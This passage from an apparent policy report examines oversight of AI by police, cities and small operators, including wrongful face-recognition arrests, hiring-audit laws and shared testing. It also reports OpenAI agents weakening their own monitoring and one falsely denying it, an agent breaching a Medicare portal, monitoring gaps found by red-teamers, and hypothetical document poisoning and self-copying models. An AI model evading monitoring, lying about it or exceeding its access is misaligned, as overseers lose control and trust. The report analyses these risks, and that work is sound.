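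3. The investigating officer telephoned Dillon, who denied everything and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose.
4. Another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been busy during the incident. She picked Dillon.
5. A search of licence plate cameras found no trace of Dillon's two vehicles in the county around the date of the incident.
6. The investigating officer applied for an arrest warrant. He cited the match and the manager's choice but left out the plate search, the phone call and the manager's remark that the suspect was a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant.

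The 93 percent figure measured how similar the two faces were once the software had turned them into numbers, not how likely Dillon was to be the suspect. The statewide system that Florida police share held more than 38.5 million photographs in 2022, and a search of that many will usually find someone who looks like the suspect, even if the suspect isn't in the system.

The manager's choice added much less evidence than it seemed to. The software had picked Dillon because he resembled the suspect. Police normally choose the other photographs in a line-up to resemble the person they are investigating, in this case Dillon, so he probably looked more like the suspect than anyone else in the set did. According to the complaint, witnesses picked the software's false match from a set of photographs in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests publicly known at the time.

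Police needed no knowledge of AI to make the missing checks. They could have shown the photographs to the girl, looked for a scar in the footage or asked McDonald's who had paid for the order. Under the department's written policy, a match was only a lead, but the policy didn't specify what other evidence an officer needed before asking for a warrant.

### Seventeen known cases

Two later reports bring the count to at least 16, and probably 17. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) covers Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit go ahead and saw "good reason" to think he would not have faced a warrant if the detective had explained how he identified Vizcay Osorio. The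 detective denies wrongdoing. Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) covers a man wrongly arrested by Jacksonville officers. It calls him "Nick", so he is probably not one of the 15 people already named.

Police often already had evidence that a facial recognition match was wrong. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, report that Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and that Trevis Williams, in New York, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

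Organisations can also pass on a face recognition match without warning that it came from software. A bank investigator looking into fraud in Maryland sent a suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through face recognition and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition software, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her. Williams spent six months in jail. Her social media posts would have placed her in Oklahoma, but no detective checked where she had been.

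These cases are good evidence that missing checks cause harm, since a few hours of ordinary detective work would have cleared most of these people. They are weaker evidence about recipients that can't check their AI, because most of these forces could have investigated the suspects but were careless. Although an officer can't tell much from a score of 93 percent, any officer can find out where a suspect lives.

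Nobody can calculate an error rate from the ACLU's list of wrongful arrests. BuzzFeed News found that people at some 1,803 agencies had run almost 340,000 searches with a single product, Clearview, by February 2020. Some of these were tests or demonstrations, and no comparable figure exists for later years. The number of wrongful arrests is also uncertain, because an innocent person who accepts a plea bargain is unlikely to appear on the list.

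### Big forces dominate the list

Small forces don't seem to account for more than their share of wrongful arrests, as they should if weak oversight capacity were the main cause. Twelve of the 17 known arrests (71 percent) trace back to forces that serve at least 250,000 people, including three to Detroit's and two to the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. *Local Police Departments Personnel, 2020* (Goodison 2022) reports that forces of that size make up about 1 percent of US local police departments and employ 41 percent of their officers. The comparison is rough, partly because Goodison's figures leave out sheriffs' offices.

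Small forces may use face recognition less. When Virginia surveyed its police departments in 2025, lack of money was the most common reason they gave for not using it. A fair comparison would count wrongful arrests per search, and small forces could still do worse on that measure. Big cities also have more reporters and civil rights lawyers to expose cases. Oliver and Kugler (2022) noted that most research on police surveillance had covered only the largest departments.

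Virginia also shows how unreliable official counts can be. State law requires police to publish their use of face recognition every year, and for 2023 and 2024 no department reported any. But in the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies 2025 Report* (2025), three of 154 departments said they had used it. Two had withheld the information to protect investigations, which the law allows, and the third didn't know that it had to report.

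A small police force can act on a false match from another force's software. In Dillon's case, Jacksonville Beach got its match from a bigger neighbour, which allegedly passed on a number without the caveats. At least 196 agencies had access to the shared Florida system in 2022, and the ACLU of Florida links a second wrongful arrest to it. Sharing could work well if the larger force checked the image and explained the result.

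### Attackers with cheap or resold models

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to AI models. Both routes avoid the checks that developers apply to their own customers.

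The centre's account supports the claim that AI spreads without its safeguards and that criminals exploit this. It doesn't show how many attacks would have happened anyway. Without open models, some of these attackers would probably have used stolen accounts or older tools.

The centre also judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of existing kinds, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. This is encouraging for organisations that install updates promptly and protect their passwords, but many small organisations have nobody responsible for doing so. A dental practice that has never bought any AI may still lose its patients' records to an attacker who uses it. A competent IT contractor would help the practice, whereas the ability to audit an AI system would not.

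Publishing a fix for a software flaw shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the update. This used to take skill and time, but Epoch AI's October 2026 work with GLM-5.3 found that AI can now do much of it quickly and fairly cheaply. An organisation that takes a month to update was always exposed for that month, but more attackers can now take advantage of the delay, so updates matter more than they used to.

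Japan's figures are consistent with a large rise in attacks. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. However, the number of reports may exceed the number of attacks, because one break-in at a shared supplier could lead many of its customers to file. The total also doesn't show whether the victims were small. Comparing organisations that install updates within days with similar ones that take months would be a much better test of whether weak defences explain the rise.

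### Failures at OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies with the most money and expertise also fail to control their AI. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring software. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

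In June, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia is a rich country with capable regulators, but its government did not hear about the breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

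Outside evaluators have found gaps in the companies' checks too. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). When they started, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI says it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

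METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. In its October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would have prevented the harm. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also suggested to METR that monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

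These failures show that money and staff are not enough, but they don't refute the idea that weaker oversight leads to more harm. OpenAI and Anthropic work with the most capable models, often before anyone else has them and sometimes with safeguards switched off, so they face problems that a town council doesn't. METR's reasoning also applies to everyone who receives AI later, because a model's limited capability protects a small recipient as much as it protects Anthropic, without the supplier having to do anything. This protection weakens as models improve.

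### Why the careful can look worse

OpenAI has published 19 incidents. Most companies have published none, which doesn't mean they have had none. Suppose two companies each have 100 failures in a year. One has good monitoring, finds 80 and publishes 40. The other finds 10 and publishes none. Counting published incidents would make the second company look safer, although it missed 90 failures and the first missed 20.

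This bias affects nearly all the evidence on harm. It probably makes large police forces look worse than small ones and AI developers look worse than their customers. Organisations also have a reason not to look for failures, since a company that finds and publishes its own may face lawsuits and bad publicity that its rivals avoid. Having the same outsider examine a random sample of each organisation's work could reduce this bias, because the result wouldn't depend on what the organisation noticed or chose to admit. Ontario's evaluators did roughly this when they gave every AI scribe the same two recordings.

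### An illustrative calculation

Even a rare kind of failure adds up if enough organisations use AI. The number that nobody notices is:

undetected failures = tasks × failure rate × (1 − share detected)

Suppose an AI agent fails seriously once in every million tasks. Ten large operators together run 10 million tasks and detect 90 percent of the failures. Ten thousand small operators together run 100 million tasks and detect 30 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the harm depends on how often agents fail, how many tasks they run and what share of the failures operators detect.

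| | Ten large operators | Ten thousand small operators |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in all | 10 million | 100 million |
| Failures | 10 | 100 |
| Share detected | 90% | 30% |
| Undetected failures | 1 | 70 |
| Damage, if every failure is equally bad | 1 | 70 |
| Damage, if a large operator's failure is 100 times as bad | 100 | 70 |

Small operators miss 70 times as many failures as large ones, because they run ten times as many tasks and miss failures at seven times the rate. If they detected failures as well as large operators do, they would still miss ten times as many.

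The ranking reverses if a failure at a large operator does more than 70 times as much damage as one at a small operator. A large operator may do more damage per failure because it serves more people and may run a more capable model with access to more systems. An agent that sends a wrong bill at a village water company affects one household, while the same mistake in a national tax system could affect millions. Nobody has measured this ratio, so the comparison between large and small operators remains open.

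Small operators also learn little from experience. In this calculation, each runs 10,000 tasks, so about 99 in 100 will have no failures. Their managers could reasonably conclude that the system is safe and that checking it is a waste of money. Only someone who collects results from thousands of operators would see the 100 failures.

The formula has two weaknesses. Detection doesn't always prevent harm, since an operator may discover a wrong payment only after the money is gone. The formula also treats failures as separate events. If thousands of operators run the same model, one unusual input could make many copies fail in the same hour, which is much worse than 70 failures spread over a year.

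### From missed failures to a catastrophe

Seventy missed failures at 70 small firms would be bad for those firms, but they wouldn't be a catastrophe. To get from one to the other, an argument based on the number of weakly supervised copies needs four premises:

1. A widely used model has a fault or tendency that could do serious harm.
2. Most copies share it.
3. The people supervising them don't notice it in time.
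4. The copies cause harm together, or the damage from one spreads to others.

The first premise is plausible because, in OpenAI's incidents, some of its agents did dangerous things nobody had asked for. The second is almost certain for unmodified copies of one model. The third is likely for many recipients, since so few of the New South Wales councils even had a list of their AI systems.

The fourth premise has much less support. There is no particular reason to expect separate copies to fail at the same time unless something triggers them, such as a faulty update, a date that the software handles badly or a malicious instruction that one agent emails to another. Any of these could happen, and they would do the most damage where agents can move money or control machines without approval, and the least where each agent only drafts text for someone to read. Even a recipient that can't test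 its model can choose whether to give its agents those powers or limit them to drafting.

### Small operators of critical infrastructure

A local failure in power, water or hospitals could lead to wider harm. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI and the security of such infrastructure. They think that operators are adopting AI faster than methods for checking it are maturing, and that some staff use unapproved tools.

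Their example is an electricity company that buys an AI assistant to help its engineers diagnose faults. An attacker alters one of the documents the assistant uses. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching operation that is unsafe but looks routine, and a tired engineer accepts it. The operation strains neighbouring parts of the grid. Other software then reuses the wrong information, so it takes longer to work out what happened.

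Each step is believable, but the scenario is hypothetical. Thapa and colleagues also don't compare large operators with small ones. A water company that serves 5,000 people can poison at most those 5,000, so the harm would be terrible but local. Having many small operators may even limit the damage if they run different systems. But if they all buy the same assistant from one vendor, an attacker who gets into the vendor's documents can reach all of them. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared AI components can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure.

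This path ends in catastrophe only if small operators give AI control over equipment, many of them depend on the same supplier, and their manual backups fail. An operator can stop this sequence by requiring human approval and keeping a way to run the plant without the software. Thapa and colleagues call the general approach bounded deployment, which means limiting what an AI system may do, what it is connected to and how far its mistakes can spread.

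### Losing control of an open model

Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they can't stop it. Much of the research on preventing this assumes that whoever runs the system takes basic precautions. Some people who run open models will take none, and a few may tell the model to copy itself or resist being switched off.

If a capable open model is downloaded thousands of times, somebody will almost certainly run it carelessly. It is much less certain that the model could then survive on its own. It would have to pay for or steal computers, copy itself and avoid the people trying to shut it down. A model the size of GLM-5.2 is too large to hide on somebody's laptop, and a hosting company that noticed it could cut it off. Smaller models are easier to hide but less capable.

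Many researchers have worried less about AI spreading to organisations that cannot audit it than about loss of control inside the leading companies. Those companies will have the most capable models first, so dangerous behaviour should appear there before it appears in open models. Defenders would then have a warning and better models to use. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the companies would notice the behaviour and tell people about it. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods and the three months of silence over Medicare are both reasons to doubt that. The warning would also be short, since open models are only months behind.

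Tests before release can also give false comfort. People can improve an old model years later with new training methods or better software around it, so a model that couldn't survive on its own at release might later be able to, and by then nobody can recall the copies. Limited capability is probably still the main reason not to expect this kind of catastrophe soon, but it is also the part of the argument most likely to change.

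### The danger of a few hands

Keeping the most capable AI with a handful of companies and governments could also lead to catastrophe. Anyone who wants to seize control of a country today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group that controlled it, such as the leaders of a state or an AI company, would need far fewer people to cooperate. Outsiders without comparable AI would find it harder to detect or resist such a plan.

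Concentration also makes accidents worse, because one fault or government order can then affect everyone, as happened in June 2026. The leading companies' record gives little reason to trust them to be the only ones with AI.

Whether having more holders of a dangerous AI system raises the risk of catastrophe depends on the kind of catastrophe. Suppose that any one holder could cause a disaster alone, for example by releasing a pathogen, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The yearly risk is about 0.01 percent with ten holders and about 9.5 percent with ten thousand. But if the disaster requires one group to overpower everyone else, adding capable rivals makes it less likely.

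A middle course is probably possible, because preventing a monopoly doesn't require thousands of holders. Several competing developers, plus some independent states and universities that can run and examine their own models, would provide much of the protection. Many transfers to small recipients add little to it. A town that rents a model through an API gains no power over the developer, who can still shut off access. Police who buy face recognition gain power over residents, but not over the company that sold it. Open weights do move control away from developers, so restricting them would weaken that protection more than making a police force test its software would.

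## Duties placed on recipients, and whether they are enforced

A police force required to test its software may not do so if nobody checks. Federal grants rarely require testing, and developers' usage policies cover misuse rather than mistakes, so the duty usually has to come from a law. Legislators have tried several kinds of duty, and each depends on the recipient already having part of the oversight capacity it needs.

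| Duty | Example | What the recipient must already be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | New York City's law on hiring software | Know what it uses and get the data to test it |
| Publish a list | New York City's report on its own algorithms | Know what it uses |
| Get approval | San Francisco's surveillance law | Know what it is buying and judge the effects |
| Supervise use | The EU AI Act | Notice failures and stop the system |
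| Expand in stages | Utah's AI acne prescriptions | Notice failures, count them and stop the system |

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or filters candidates for jobs and promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool has to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

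The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 45 of the women. The impact ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software, though it may face a lawsuit under other laws.

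For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for these audits in autumn 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and only 11 had posted both.

Audits from 18 of the 391 employers, about 5 percent, don't establish the compliance rate, because it's unclear how many of the employers the law covers. The law applies only if the software's score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules them. Employers judge for themselves whether their software meets this test, and two companies with identical software can reach different answers. The 18 audits would mean 90 percent compliance if only 20 employers had a tool that the law covers, but 9 percent if 200 did. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, because an outsider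 who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law.

When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Some employers seem to have broken the law. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. That would help explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. An employer with a bad result may prefer to risk a city fine rather than publish evidence that could be used against it in a discrimination lawsuit.

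*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search, which took hundreds of hours and by November 2024 had found only 44 reports covering 116 audits. It found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

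The posted audits are also weaker than they look, partly because many applicants don't state their race or sex. In the example above, suppose the software also rejected 30 people who hadn't given their sex. If all 30 were women, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 130, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported ratios that looked acceptable, but missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

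Even a conscientious employer can have trouble getting the access an audit needs. Most employers lease the software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can examine the model or its training data. The law binds the employer and not the vendor, so the vendor can refuse access even if the employer hires a skilled auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

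### The city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city department responsible for enforcement relied mostly on complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from a consultancy that works on such audits, reports that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

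Few complaints would be likely even with a working hotline, because a rejected candidate rarely knows that software was involved.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence and their data. The department knew about the 32 companies because they had all published an audit, so its review would have missed any employer that ignored the law entirely.

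The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and too few resources to do much beyond answering complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and another in part. But it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations, the steps most likely to reveal how many employers are breaking the law. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

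None of this shows whether the law has reduced discrimination. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

### Publishing a list

Requiring recipients to list their AI tools is much less demanding than requiring them to audit those tools. New York City requires its agencies to report annually on the algorithmic tools they use, and a city spokesperson told City & State (2026) that the March 2026 report documented a record number. Because the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, the record could reflect more AI, better reporting or both.

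Self-reporting works poorly when an agency doesn't know that it has AI, or doesn't know that it has a duty to report it, as happened at one of the Virginia police departments. A regulator could check a list by picking a few agencies at random and comparing their reports with their invoices and installed software, which takes patience but little knowledge of AI.

### Approval before use

Some US cities require departments to get elected officials' approval before they use surveillance technology. San Francisco passed one of these laws in 2019. The fullest account of how it has worked is the San Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025). Before a 2024 amendment simplified some of the steps, a purchase went like this:

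1. The department wrote an impact report on how it would use the technology and the data.
2. A committee of city officials turned the report into a draft policy and made a recommendation.
3. The city posted both documents online at least 30 days before the vote.
4. The Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, could adopt the policy if it found that the benefits outweighed the costs and that the policy protected civil rights.
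5. The department reported every year on how it used the technology and whether it worked. It now does so every two years.

By August 2024 the city had 53 approved policies, so the law has had some effect. The law also bans the use of face recognition, but a department may buy a product with that function if it keeps the function turned off. Somebody then has to check that it stays off.

The law has large gaps. It let departments keep using the technology they already had until the board voted on a policy, which gave them little reason to hurry. More than five years later, 31 of these technologies still had no approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police. The district attorney has exempted 26 technologies and the sheriff 22 by certifying that the law would obstruct their work. As a result, the law covers GPS trackers used by the probation department but not those used by the sheriff.

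Voters widened the gaps in March 2024 by passing Proposition E, the Larsen-backed measure that lets police try new technology for a year without approval. Police must then submit a policy, but they can keep using the technology until the board decides. By then officers may depend on it, and the board would have to take it away from them instead of declining to buy it.

An elected council can still vote down a purchase, as Denver's did with its Flock extension, although the mayor's office kept the cameras running. Council members need no technical skill to cast such a vote, but they do need it to judge whether a plate reader is accurate enough, and an impact report written by the department that wants the cameras may not help them much.

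Research comparing these laws is fairly positive but old. Mailyn Fidler reviewed 14 of them and wrote in Lawfare that their procedures "show promise", though cities could do more to stop vendors from hiding products behind nondisclosure agreements. Fidler and Liu (2020) described the laws as reasonably successful so far and studied what had blocked them in other cities. Both articles came out before San Francisco's board adopted its first policy in 2021, so they are better evidence of that law's design than of its results.

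### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most duties on the companies that provide AI systems, but it also binds the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. A deployer of a high-risk system, such as software for hiring or for deciding who gets welfare benefits, has to:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to supervise the system
- use suitable input data, as far as it controls the data
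- monitor the system, stop using it if it appears dangerous and report serious incidents
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, if it controls them.

Public bodies must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use many of these systems. The provider has to test the system and the deployer mainly has to monitor it, which is a sensible division of labour. But the deployer still needs someone who can recognise a mistake that looks plausible.

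Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies one of these models generally counts as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company then has to document its changes and the data it added, and follow a copyright policy.

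Very few small recipients will reach that threshold. A council that trains an open model on its planning documents might use a tiny fraction of the original computing power, so it would have no duty under these rules to check whether the training had weakened the model's safeguards. It would have other duties if it used the model for a high-risk purpose.

Small firms get relief on penalties and paperwork, but the Act doesn't exempt them from a deployer's duties. The maximum fine for breaking those duties is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A small firm with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. Small providers can also use simpler technical documentation and get priority access to sandboxes, where regulators supervise trials of new systems.

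Nobody yet knows how well deployers will comply, because most of the duties on high-risk systems haven't started. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the first date applies to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and the second to AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. The amendment also gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August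 2025.

The delay gives small organisations more time to prepare. It also lets a town use hiring software for another year before the Act requires anyone there to supervise it.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah makes a company's permission to use AI in medical care depend on evidence. In October 2026 it let the company Nolla Health use AI to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

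The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a slightly different account. Two physicians must approve each early prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a rule that blocks a prescription, for example because the patient is pregnant. In the last stage, physicians review at least 10 percent of cases every month.

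Suppose the physicians find no failures in the first 500 cases. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have come up yet. The highest rate *p* that is reasonably consistent with 500 clean cases is the one that would produce such a run 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.6%

If the service went on to treat 10,000 patients, a rate of 0.6 percent would mean 60 wrong prescriptions. That may be tolerable for acne cream but would not be for a drug that can kill. The calculation also assumes that physicians notice every failure. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to about 1.2 percent.

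Averages can hide a problem with one drug or one kind of patient. If 10 of the 500 patients received a particular cream and all 10 prescriptions were right, the failure rate for that cream could still be as high as 26 percent. Utah seems to have recognised this in an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the office now requires 250 in each group of medications. This lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.2 percent for a group with no observed failures.

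The final stage detects sudden changes well but protects individual patients poorly. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, five are wrong and physicians check a random 10 percent. They have a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of seeing at least one of the five. If a model update raises the number of wrong prescriptions to 50, the chance is more than 99 percent. Either way, about nine in ten of the wrong prescriptions go unreviewed that month.

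Utah has other protections for rare failures. The AI can't prescribe pills or treat minors, and patients can ask for a human physician at any time. The company must report a severe reaction within 24 hours, which pauses the AI's independent prescribing and restores full review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants the permission for 12 months and bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

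Physicians have been among the critics of Utah's approach. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they wanted the state to suspend the prescription refill pilot immediately. The pilot continued, and a board working group now discusses proposals with the AI office.

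The agreement requires Nolla to have the expertise, the money and a monitoring plan before it starts. Most small recipients would not meet those requirements. A rural clinic could still use the same method with a system it had bought, but it would need a physician with time to review 500 cases and someone outside the clinic to decide whether the results were good enough.

### Paperwork and unofficial tools

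Critics often object that these duties create paperwork without improving safety, especially when the recipient is small. San Francisco's experience gives this objection some support. The city assigned one full-time employee to administer its law, which requires the same approval process for a device that anonymously counts people entering a park as for a drone that can recognise faces. The San Francisco Controller's Office thinks the city may be wasting effort on harmless technology while exempting some of the riskiest.

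San Jose avoids much of this by sorting uses by risk. Its privacy office can approve a low-risk use with little review, while a high-risk use needs public consultation and a council vote. The office has four full-time employees and one part-time. For its 2023 reports on the police's plate readers and gunshot detector, it checked access logs and the systems' accuracy rather than relying only on what the police wrote. The paperwork problem therefore seems to come partly from poor design and too few staff, but a town of 5,000 people can't afford to hire four privacy officers.

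Strict duties can also push people towards unapproved tools. If a city takes a year to approve a transcription program, some employees will probably use a free one in the meantime. Ontario's staff mostly used unapproved AI websites even though they had an approved one. They may just have preferred the other tools, but a rule on official tools would still not have covered most of what they used.

The best reply to both objections is that hardly anyone pays for checks without a duty to do so. The New South Wales audits offer some support, since the agencies that had to follow an AI policy had better oversight than the councils that didn't, though the agencies were also larger. Despite its faults, New York's law got some employers to pay for audits and gave researchers their first collection of audits to examine.

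Weak enforcement can discourage employers from publishing bad audit results, because publishing them invites a lawsuit while publishing nothing may bring no response from the city. Protecting employers from lawsuits over the results they publish would encourage disclosure, but it could also leave rejected candidates without a remedy. Limiting the protection to employers that fix the problem promptly would be a reasonable compromise.

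A cheaper fix would be to require every employer above a certain size to file a one-page statement on whether it uses hiring software and, if so, why the law does or doesn't apply. The city could then calculate a compliance rate, check a random sample of the employers that answered no, and fine those that lied. Small agencies could file a similar statement about their AI without hiring an expert, but they would still need help to find out whether the AI works.

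## Shared testing, training and technical help for recipients

Testing one version of an AI product costs about the same whoever does it. If a thousand towns each test the same product, they pay for the same work a thousand times, and many of them can't afford to do it even once. One competent body could instead test it and publish the results for every town to use. This is a strong argument for sharing the part of the work that is the same everywhere, but not the rest.

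### The cost of testing alone

Suppose a thorough accuracy test of a report-writing program costs $20,000, and a smaller check on a town's own recordings costs $1,000. A thousand towns working alone would spend:

1,000 × ($20,000 + $1,000) = $21 million

If one body ran the accuracy test for all of them and each town did only its own small check, the total would be:

$20,000 + (1,000 × $1,000) = $1.02 million

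Each town's share of the accuracy test would be $20. If the vendor released four updates a year and each needed a new test, the share would rise to $80 a year. A town that ran all four tests alone would pay $80,000, at least ten times what Code Four would have cost Heber City.

Towns are unlikely to arrange this by themselves. If the results of a $20,000 test were worth $500 to each of 1,000 towns, they would be worth $500,000 in total. But no town would spend $20,000 to gain $500, and each would rather wait for another to pay. A state government, an association or a charity usually has to pay instead.

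A bad shared test also misleads everyone who relies on it. Supply Ontario vetted AI scribes for the province's clinics but gave accuracy only 4 percent of the marks, so every clinic that trusted its list relied on the same weak check. In the example of the towns, a second test by a different team would add $20 per town, which seems a low price for protection against a bad first test.

Some of the work has to stay local:

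| Part of oversight capacity | What others can do | What the recipient still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is in use | List products that contain AI | Check its own invoices and software |
| Access to test | Negotiate access for every buyer | Keep its own inputs and outputs |
| Skill to test | Run the test and explain the results | Try the product on local data |
| Noticing failures | Circulate reports of faults | Look for errors in its own work |
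| Power to correct or stop | Draft contract terms | Decide when to use them |

Face recognition already has a shared test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology runs vendors' software on the same sets of images and publishes the error rates. But those error rates could not have shown the police in Jacksonville Beach that a photograph of a computer screen was a poor image to search with, or prompted them to look for Robert Dillon's scar.

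Each town decides for itself whether to stop using a tool, because towns can reasonably disagree about the same test result. If a plate reader misreads 3 percent of plates, one town might accept that for counting traffic, while another might not because its officers stop drivers based on a match.

### The GovAI Coalition

The GovAI Coalition is the largest American attempt at sharing. It began in 2023 after vendors were reluctant to answer San José's questions about privacy and their use of data, according to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. Staff in other cities had the same problem, and about 50 agencies joined a first meeting that November. By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members at over 900 agencies, as GovTech's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit* reports. San José's council had just voted to make it independent so that it could raise money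 more easily.

The coalition offers its members a policy template, a governance handbook, an incident response plan and a vendor agreement. Its *AI Policy Template* (2025) commits an agency to reviewing the risks of its AI systems and holding vendors to its standards by contract. In a presentation, the GovAI Coalition (2025) tells new members to choose an "AI Expert" from their existing staff. The expert doesn't need to know anything about AI yet, which is realistic for a small town but limits what the expert can find. Members also share contracts that others can reuse. The presentation lists more than 100 of these in one place and more than 50 in another, and neither figure is a count of the contracts that give the buyer a right to test.

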